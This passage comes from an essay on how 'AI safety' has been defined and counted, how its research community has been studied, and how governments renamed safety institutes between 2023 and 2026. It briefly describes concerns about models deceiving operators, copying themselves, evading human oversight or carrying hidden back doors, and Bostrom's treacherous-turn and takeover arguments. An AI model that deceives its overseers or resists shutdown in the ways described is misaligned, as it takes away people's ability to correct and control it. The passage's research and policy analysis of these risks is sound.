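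The count of zero depends partly on how Silva and Oduro classified papers. Their rules put most work on social bias in language models under ethics, so a paper on racial bias could seldom count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely partly on measures that avoid the problem, such as where the race-focused papers appeared. More than half of those papers were at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5 percent of all the papers.

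This evidence strongly supports Silva and Oduro's claim that the field's papers leave Black communities out. A count of papers can't establish their explanation, that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". Their claim that part of the safety movement's thinking comes from eugenics needs evidence from intellectual history. They found only 28 papers about catastrophes, a result they call surprising, and this complicates the idea that researchers neglect racial harm because they are busy with catastrophes.

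### A 2025 definition and papers from 2020

Silva and Oduro define safety as work on highly capable systems that guards against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from leading AI companies' safety frameworks and from research agendas, mostly from 2025, because those companies now use it to decide which risks to act on. That is a good reason in a study of the present, but it limits what a historian can learn from the figure for 2020. The figure measures how much research from that year resembles what companies called safety five years later, not how many researchers in 2020 thought they were working on safety.

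Researchers have long studied inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Silva and Oduro count such a study as reliability if the model is a narrow image classifier, but as safety if it is a language model. A researcher who switched from images to chatbots between 2020 and 2025 would therefore have entered the safety count without changing subject. The move to language models was a major change, but some of the rise in the safety count comes from researchers continuing the same work on a different kind of model.

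With a wider definition of safety, the share of papers about it grows by a smaller factor. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that another 8 percent of papers each year dealt with the reliability of ordinary systems. If those counted as safety too, the share would rise from 8.5 to 14.4 percent, a factor of 1.7, compared with about 13 under the narrow definition.

Published counts differ in much the same way. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the leading conferences by keyword and included discrimination, harmful content and factual errors. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, uses an even broader definition. Its *How we define AI safety* includes research that helps AI systems do what they are for "with minimal adverse side effects", though the staff warn that no objective definition exists. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the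 resulting numbers. A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrow definition, with almost the same classes as Silva and Oduro.

| Count | Where it looked | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophe | 0.5% of papers in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences | Nearly the same | 0.7% in 2020, 1.0% in 2022, 6.1% in 2025 |
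| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI and language conferences | Also discrimination, harmful content, factual errors | About 9% in 2022, about 12% in 2025 |
| ETO | English-language research articles generally | Also robustness, explainability, bias, testing | Up 312% from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research |

Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share grew sixfold under the LessWrong post's definition and by about a third under Chalkidis and Søgaard's. ETO uses one of the broadest definitions but reports a low share because it compares safety with all AI research, not only with papers at a few selective conferences.

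Silva and Oduro tested the effect of definitions on 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Only 27.3 percent met the narrower definition. They classified most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. The two studies' labels matched for 81 percent of the ethics papers, so most of the disagreement is about what counts as safety.

Counts that use similar definitions can also differ on which topics were most studied. In the LessWrong post's count, defence against altered inputs was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's count for 2020, more than half the papers were about understanding models. Both counts cover only a few dozen papers a year, so a handful of decisions about borderline papers can change which topic appears largest.

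A better method would follow Koselleck's advice to trace both the meanings of a word and the names of a thing. Someone could count the papers that use the term "AI safety" each year, and separately count work on a fixed list of problems, such as the five that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. None of these studies makes both counts. If the two trends diverged, it would mean that people had begun to use the term differently or to call the problems by another name.

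### What conferences leave out

People who worry most about catastrophe often publish on forums and blogs instead of in papers. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. They explain in their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, that their data at first showed a spurious decline in arXiv papers on alignment, and that they corrected the dataset.

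Laboratories and evaluators also publish much of their work as reports, so a count of conference papers would not include METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Some work is never published. Juric and colleagues noted that MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private.

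The count of 28 papers is therefore a poor estimate of how much work people do on scheming or biological risk. The LessWrong post found 101 papers on the same four topics among 2,328 safety papers, partly because it included 2026. That is still only about 4 percent, and according to the post, a large part of safety research never reaches these conferences.

### Old scenarios as topics and as motives

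Few papers in conference proceedings are about superintelligent agents, hidden aims or lost control, so the old scenarios do not appear to dominate research. Interpretability, which examines the inside of models, accounts for 35 percent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Attacking models to find their weaknesses accounts for 19 percent and alignment training for 18 percent. More than a third of the safety papers describe no harm.

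The newcomers also seem to have weaker ties to the organisations that grew up around those scenarios. In the LessWrong post's count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers a wider field, shows that articles with American authors grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024 and those with Chinese authors by 365 percent. Many of these researchers probably came to the subject through testing or robustness, without any particular view about superintelligence.

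But a paper's topic does not reliably show why it was written. Someone who fears Bostrom's treacherous turn has good reason to study how models work internally, because good behaviour in tests would not reassure them. An engineer who wants to find out why a chatbot gives wrong answers may write nearly the same paper. Both papers count as interpretability, and a 200-word abstract seldom shows which motive was behind it.

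The old scenarios seem to supply few of the field's topics, but they may still influence which existing problems count as safety. The narrow definition groups training methods, attacks on chatbots and studies of model internals with loss of control, and leaves racial discrimination to another field. A person who had never heard of superintelligence would have little reason to divide the problems this way.

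## Interviews, fieldwork and studies of public argument

An abstract seldom shows why somebody wrote a paper or what future they had in mind. Some social scientists have therefore studied the people who write the papers by examining the institutions that bring them together, interviewing them, or closely reading what they tell the public. Critics of the field, who have their own expectations about AI, wrote most of these studies.

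### A community that trains its own experts

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They said it formed from overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

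Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites where this community does its work: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to make a career of reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The researchers say that real people follow much the same path.

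Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A forecast of early AGI, for example, gives students a reason to change careers, and some of those students may later write forecasts themselves. Members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which spreads their ideas well beyond the forums.

The community lost a major source of money in 2022 when the Future Fund, a grant-maker connected to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, dissolved after FTX went bankrupt. The fund had committed large sums earlier that year. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. It had other funders, but its survival suggests that something besides one rich donor's money held it together.

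The description is convincing, though much of it would fit any successful science. Physicists also recruit students, award prizes and decide among themselves which problems matter. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so they cannot show that the loop is tighter in AI safety than elsewhere. The existence of the loop also doesn't show whether a community corrects its mistakes. The misread spreadsheet behind Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and amateurs is mixed evidence on this, since someone inside the community found the error, but only after four years.

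Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues, from a journalist's perspective, that AI safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. A companion project that Ahmed presented at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studies how alignment researchers work, which forum posts and prize announcements show only indirectly.

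### Seventeen insiders

People who share a forum and a funder can still expect different things. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held from March 2023 to February 2024, for the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. "Human-level" meant able to do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person.

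Seven people expected the first such system to resemble the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven were partly giving advice about research. They thought people should concentrate on language models, whether or not these were likely to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that does not exist yet. Daniel Filan, one of the sceptics, recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He suspected that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

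They also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Four thought a very fast rise to superintelligence was likely once AI could do AI research, and one thought it was unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

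Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence, none of which requires a single AI pursuing a plan. The interviewees also disagreed about past mistakes. Some blamed the community for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, while others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause.

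McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so although seven people accepted the takeover story, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. McLean also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which makes disagreement look more common than it would in a random sample. But the selection also left out some disagreement, because everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

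Even so, the interviews show that not everyone who works on AI safety expects the single machine and sudden leap in capability that Bostrom described. They also support part of Ahmed and colleagues' diagnosis, since common complaints included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument.

### Thirty-one texts and the hurry to act

Experts may say different things in interviews than they do in public. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, who apply Koselleck's idea of a mobilising concept to AI, read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist, 3 as mixed and 5 as critical of both camps. They also looked for common themes and compared the writers' claims with research on what AI could do.

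They group what they found under four headings:

- **Human nature.** Writers compare machine intelligence with human intelligence and treat "humanity" as a single group that AI will save or destroy. This hides differences between, say, the poorly paid workers who label data and the shareholders who profit from it.
- **Agency.** Writers describe AI as escaping control, then present themselves as the people who can control it. In the same year that the Future of Life Institute's open letter described an "out-of-control race", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that government and industry could manage the risks together.
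- **Economics.** Enthusiasts want competition with little regulation. Catastrophists want regulation, but mainly against extinction, which leaves out questions such as how to share work and income.
- **Time.** Both camps say that AI is accelerating and that people must act at once, either to speed it up or to stop it.

The last theme matters most for their conclusion. Democratic decisions take time, because people must first argue about what the problem is. They quote the literary scholar Elaine Scarry on the assumption made in an emergency, that "either one can think or one can act". Emergencies also favour whoever seems best placed to respond, and with AI that is often the companies that build it. They connect this with Koselleck's observation that a mobilising concept gives people a duty to act but relieves them of responsibility, because the promised future appears to be arriving by itself.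 Talk of acceleration therefore makes AI a political subject while leaving citizens little to decide.

This is a good account of how the texts work, but Garibay-Petersen and colleagues did not study any parliament or group of voters to see whether the room for choice really shrank. They also chose the texts to represent known positions, so the split of 13 enthusiasts to 10 catastrophists does not measure the balance of public opinion. In *Expecting AGI*, Watters describes a study that would track expectations of AGI in national US newspapers over time. It would show what large audiences have read, but not what they thought of it.

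Urgent demands also differ in how much time they leave for deliberation. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which would give a parliament more time, whereas the enthusiasts' demand to build as fast as possible would give it less. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that critics of both camps also wrote that "it is indeed time to act". Urgency alone does not show that a writer wants to keep the public out. Asking who would make decisions during the pause reveals more, and the letter's supporters could reasonably give very different answers.

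### Do all sides think the future is fixed?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts as examples of sociotechnical imaginaries. They used MIRI's *The Problem* to represent people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* to represent those who want to accelerate AI, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent the critics. They compared the future described in each text, who is expected to gain and lose, the role of science, and how much room people have to change course.

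MIRI wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts markets and inventors and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants research that serves marginalised communities, pays participants for their work and respects a community's right to refuse a harmful system. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all the texts. Each presents one future as almost certain unless people accept its remedy, whether that future is extinction, stagnation or deeper inequality. They include DAIR in this finding, even though it explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path.

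"Determinism" is too strong a word for most of this, because a determinist thinks that something will happen whatever anyone does. A writer who says that disaster will follow unless governments act is making a conditional forecast. The writer may be wrong about the alternatives, but would have no reason to write a manifesto if they thought the outcome was settled.

The better part of the finding is that each text moves quickly from "this is going badly" to one kind of remedy, and says little about what to do if that remedy fails or turns out to be unnecessary. The study covers only one text for each camp, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see determinist assumptions in government policy, but say it is unclear how the ideas would have reached policymakers.

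### What 81 papers leave out

Manifestos exaggerate, so academic work might be a fairer test. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large scholarly databases, on 27 September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and papers that hardly discussed the subject, and kept 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one, looking for assumptions that the argument needed but did not defend.

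Many papers compared AI with people, often through games and benchmarks, and then drew conclusions about intelligence in general from success at those tasks. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Bareis and colleagues rightly object to this, but the main argument for expecting a takeover, which goes back to Omohundro, does not require a conscious machine.

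They also distrust the numbers. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent, and another speculated that progress in language-model agents could cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Such figures make an author sound like an expert on the future, and readers told that a measure would cut the risk may feel obliged to adopt it. But vague words are not always more honest than numbers. "Unlikely" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, so nobody can check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

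Their most striking finding is that almost no paper discussed the chips, electricity, money, companies or politics on which any future AI would depend. The papers took AI's improvement for granted. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that growth in machine intelligence would run into physical limits and falling returns to research, and that claims of an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence.

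This gap is partly due to the databases searched. Bareis and colleagues point out that much of the debate happens in books, blogs and reports, and concede that critical voices seem to publish outside the databases. People who expect AGI soon also publish elsewhere. *AI 2027* covers data centres, chips and rivalry between the United States and China at length, but it appeared after the search and, as a website, would not have been in the databases anyway.

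Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence does not establish this, because it shows only that many authors failed to defend an assumption. To show that the assumption is false, they would need evidence about chips and power supplies.

### Eugenics, transhumanism and AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that these assumptions came from seven overlapping sets of ideas, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits, and several of the others imagine superhuman minds or a civilisation spread through space. According to Truthdig's *What's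 Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the acronym dates from when Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their thesis that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. According to the summary, they also argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

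The documents support the first part best. The biologist Julian Huxley, who put forward the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society, according to Globaia's summary of the paper. Yudkowsky's institute had "Singularity" in its name. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) points to a more important link in a 2002 essay by Bostrom. Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. A peaceful, fair and sustainable society that stopped developing technology could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who uses the term only to mean "everyone might die" may not know that its definition once included this hope for a technologically mature future.

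Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to improve populations by influencing who had children, and in some countries governments sterilised people against their will. The second relies on newer technologies such as genetic engineering, and most transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Both waves tend to rank people by qualities such as intelligence, but an objection to compulsion applies only to the first.

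Gebru and Torres may have found an important source of the hopes for AGI, but the fear of machines also has other sources, which don't depend on Huxley. Wiener came to fear machines through anti-aircraft guns and a checkers program. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites his 1960 essay as an early statement of the danger, and Grba traces the idea of runaway AI through von Neumann and Good to Vinge.

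The second and third parts of the thesis, on prejudice and evading accountability, need evidence about people today. Silva and Oduro's count showed that safety papers almost never mention Black communities, which fits the claim about prejudice but does not show that eugenics is the cause. The charge of evading accountability is plausible for a company that answers every criticism by mentioning its safety team, but it fits MIRI badly, since MIRI now asks governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI.

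Critics of the thesis reply that the origin of an idea does not decide whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to study racial discrimination. Similarly, whether an AI would resist being switched off does not depend on what Julian Huxley believed. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are also writing about values, where knowing an idea's origin is more useful. A definition of catastrophe reflects a choice about what is worth saving, so it helps to know who made that choice and whom they had in mind.

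In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Globaia similarly cautions that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, Torres nevertheless describes a single movement that dates back to the early 1990s.

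Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it even if they don't care about trillions of future people. Torres, who thinks technology is likely to cause a global catastrophe, also supports a moratorium on AI research.

### The critics' own forecasts

Critics of AI forecasts also make forecasts, though they usually present them as corrections. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, who set out to separate what experience supports from what people merely expect, wrote that machines were "far from being able to replicate human intelligence" and that the speed of development was overstated. They relied largely on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the belief that later models would have much the same weaknesses was itself an expectation.

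In March 2024 the company Cognition demonstrated Devin, an AI agent for writing software, and a journalist reported it as a leap forward. A month later others alleged that Cognition had faked the demonstration. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cited the episode as one example of how people who expect rapid progress rely on anecdotes instead of sound research.

In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition used the agent Devin to break a code-breaking record that had stood since 2020. He factored an RSA challenge number, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. The security of many encryption keys depends on how hard it is to find those primes. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that Lu raised the record from 829 bits to 862. Devin adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

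That shows that the disputed 2024 demonstration, itself an anecdote, was poor evidence about where the technology was going, though it does not show that the demonstration was honest. The more general claim, that models struggle with anything much different from what they have seen, is also hard to reconcile with the time horizons that METR reported in November. Even the "confident" dates that Garibay-Petersen and colleagues criticised still look fairly plausible. Citing a January 2024 report, they quoted Altman as expecting AGI in four to five years and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting it in two to three. Several forecasters now give dates in that range.

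Other critics get the argument itself wrong. In Bostrom's argument, power is only a means to a goal. Grba sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom did not say that it would.

These results most weaken the case against urgency, which depended partly on the technology advancing more slowly than its makers said. The argument about accountability does not depend on the machines being weak. When a company uses software to reject a job applicant, the people who chose the software and decided to rely on it remain responsible, however well it works. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues had already noted that more accurate systems would not settle who should answer for a mistake. As people delegate more decisions to capable systems, it matters more who chose to delegate them and whether anyone else had a say.

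## What governments have called the problem, 2023 to 2026

Governments have a large influence on how far people hand decisions over to AI. Between 2023 and 2026, several of them set up AI safety institutes and then renamed them. Officials usually publish a new mandate with the new name, so readers can compare the machine, date, harm and responsible party in two dated descriptions of the same institute.

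Such texts are weaker evidence of what governments did. A minister can rename an institute without changing its staff's work, or keep the name and cut the budget. Mandates are more informative than names, but both mainly show how a government wanted its work to be seen.

### Bletchley and the fear of surprise

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable general-purpose models, through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Russell and MIRI had taken up the word "alignment" nine years earlier.

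The Bletchley Declaration did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it gave no dates. It called understanding the risks and how to address them "especially urgent" because AI was changing quickly and unpredictably. It said that everyone had a part to play and that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, but it did not oblige any company to act.

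The signatories also listed fairness, privacy and bias among the matters they called critically important, and John Tasioulas complained about this breadth. But they left those subjects mostly to existing efforts. Their joint agenda covered only "frontier AI risk", meaning risk from the most capable models, so in practice the summit used "safety" in a narrower sense than its list of values suggests.

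Britain announced its own institute the same month. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She also quoted Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That is an unusual purpose for a public body, but a sensible one, because it did not commit officials to a particular forecast.

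The institute planned to test models in four areas:

- Abilities that would help a criminal or a hostile state, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- The strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them.
- Loss of control, which officials described as human overseers no longer being able to constrain a system effectively.

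Under the last heading, they wanted to know whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help create more powerful AI and so bring rapid advances, the process Good had called an intelligence explosion.

The new institute could test and advise, but it depended on companies to give it access. It was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". By contrast, the American engineers who built up system safety in the 1960s could make it a condition of a missile contract.

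### From a safety summit to an impact summit

The Bletchley signatories looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but none of the next three summits was called an AI Safety Summit. The first was the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, whose declaration called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers at Seoul still discussed models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, and companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

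As the summit opened, the US Department of Commerce released a strategic vision for the American AI Safety Institute. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. "Safety fosters innovation," said Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. She planned a meeting near San Francisco later that year for similar institutes from other countries. Both governments were presenting safety as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, an argument the British founding paper had already made.

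The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that Britain declined to sign the summit's closing text on open, inclusive and ethical AI because it lacked "practical clarity". The United States did not sign either. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and its themes were people, planet and progress. By the end of that summit, the international network of AI safety institutes had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

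These titles changed partly because the hosts did, so they don't by themselves show that governments had become less concerned about danger. Each host had its own reasons for holding a summit, and a country that buys most of its AI from abroad has cause to ask who will benefit from it as well as what might go wrong. The network's new name is stronger evidence of a shift, since its members had been set up to work on safety. "Measurement" describes their staff's daily work but not its purpose, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about the danger to belong to the same network.

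### Security in London

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Safety" usually means protection from accidents, while "security" usually means protection from people who intend harm. The new name therefore suggests a future in which the main danger is people using powerful AI to do harm.

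The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of security risks. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This doesn't fit the 2023 founding paper, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of its four areas for testing. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, since the paper's list was a plan. But he also said other parts of his department would deal with bias,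 so the institute's mandate had narrowed.

It is stranger that Kyle disowned freedom of speech as a concern, because it had not been one of the testing priorities. He may have been answering critics abroad, because American officials were then accusing bodies concerned with AI safety of censorship.

Loss of control remained a concern after the change. Kyle cited the first International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, as saying that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that "we cannot afford to ignore" these risks. The trade publication Computing was therefore wrong to report that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

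The larger change was in who would do the work. In 2023 the institute planned to build its research on social harms on the work of groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The partners named in 2025 were defence scientists, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI. A partnership to assess risks does not prove that, but researchers who work with defence and security agencies will probably publish less and study questions set by people who think about enemies.

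The current mission of the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The words "safety" and "security" do not appear in that statement. The institute also develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, which goes further than minimising surprise. Anyone who judged by the name alone would expect a body that works on crime, and would miss both the research on AI risks and the work to reduce them.

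### Demonstrable risks in Washington

The American change was sharper in tone. The US Department of Commerce announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but CAISI's tests were to focus on threats to national security.

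Its mandate told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model helps somebody write malicious code, but nobody in 2025 could demonstrate that a future model would escape human control, so a risk of that kind had to wait for evidence. In Koselleck's terms, the department was asking for experience and distrusted expectation. That rule is reasonable for many technologies, but it works badly when a harm can't be reversed once it has happened, which was the Air Force's problem with nuclear missiles.

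CAISI also had to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", look for hidden back doors in foreign models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and help ensure that America dominated international standards. Raimondo had wanted to write the rules with partners who shared her values. The time scale also became shorter, since the 2024 vision had been to build up a science over time and the race with China was already under way.

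Opinions differed on how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", backed by both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competition. The two views are compatible. As MacKenzie argued, CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the tests for dangerous abilities. But the same test result can be used to warn about a model or to promote it, and the institute's purpose affects which tests it runs next and how it responds to a bad result.

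Responsibility moved further towards the security services a year later. On 2 June 2026, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency the task of arranging "secure frontier model deployment" through a voluntary scheme. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the agencies are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. Anyone could argue about which models met the 2023 definition, which was matching or exceeding the best of the day, but the public may not be able to find out where the new threshold is.

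### One sentence, written three times

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also ran a consortium of more than 280 organisations that worked on ways to measure AI. Its founding notice in 2023 promised research towards "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and called it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The new notice reuses much of the old one, including a long sentence about creating a "new measurement science". That sentence also appears on the page where organisations apply to join, which NIST updated that October, and only its ending changed.

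| Text | What the measurement science is meant to promote |
|---|---|
| NIST's *Federal Register Notice*, November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| NIST (2026), May notice | "the development and use of AI" |
| NIST, October 2026 page | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The first version then singled out the most advanced systems. By May 2026 NIST had removed "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", and by October it had also removed "use". The last line says "super intelligence" because Trump had by then ordered agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". It doesn't mean that the American standards agency had set out to help build the machine Bostrom warned about. On the same page, NIST now seeks volunteers with expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", though the application form below still uses the phrase "AI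 expertise".

The consortium's work changed less than the wording used to describe it. NIST announced that the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American-made AI, but would continue some of its earlier work. One of its six groups, on chemical and biological security, restarts an earlier group. Another has "Bias Effects" in its title and looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaked secrets and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The consortium thus continued to work on bias, which Britain had publicly dropped as a concern, but treated it as a matter of reliability.

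### "Loss of control" and "systemic risk"

The EU kept its vocabulary more stable by putting it into law. The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means that one bank's failure may cause others to fail. In the EU's AI Act, it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely and do significant damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition assumes that thousands of products will be built on a few models, so that one fault can appear across them all at once, but it includes no hostile machine and no date.

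The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment with human intentions or values as one possible source of this risk.

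The International AI Safety Report 2026, the second in Bengio's series, sorts the same dangers differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction. Its systemic risks are the effects of wide adoption on society, such as lost jobs and people's weakening ability to think and choose for themselves. The EU code counts loss of control among its four systemic risks but not mass unemployment, so two officials who agree to give priority to systemic risk could end up working on different problems.

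The definitions also differ on when loss of control begins. In the policy use that the report follows, it begins when AI systems are acting outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The EU's wording describes an earlier stage, when people can no longer rely on a shutdown command, even if the model has done nothing wrong. Britain's 2023 wording, about overseers who can't constrain a system effectively, is closer to the EU's. Wiener's operator has an off switch but learns too late that he should have pressed it. His case might meet the EU definition, but it would not meet the stricter one if he could still stop the machine after the damage. The earlier point is more useful to regulators because they can still act then.

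All three definitions describe a relation between people and machines without mentioning motives. An official can therefore test for loss of control without deciding whether a model "wants" anything, which may be why governments have adopted this phrase more widely than any other older term.

### "Pace"

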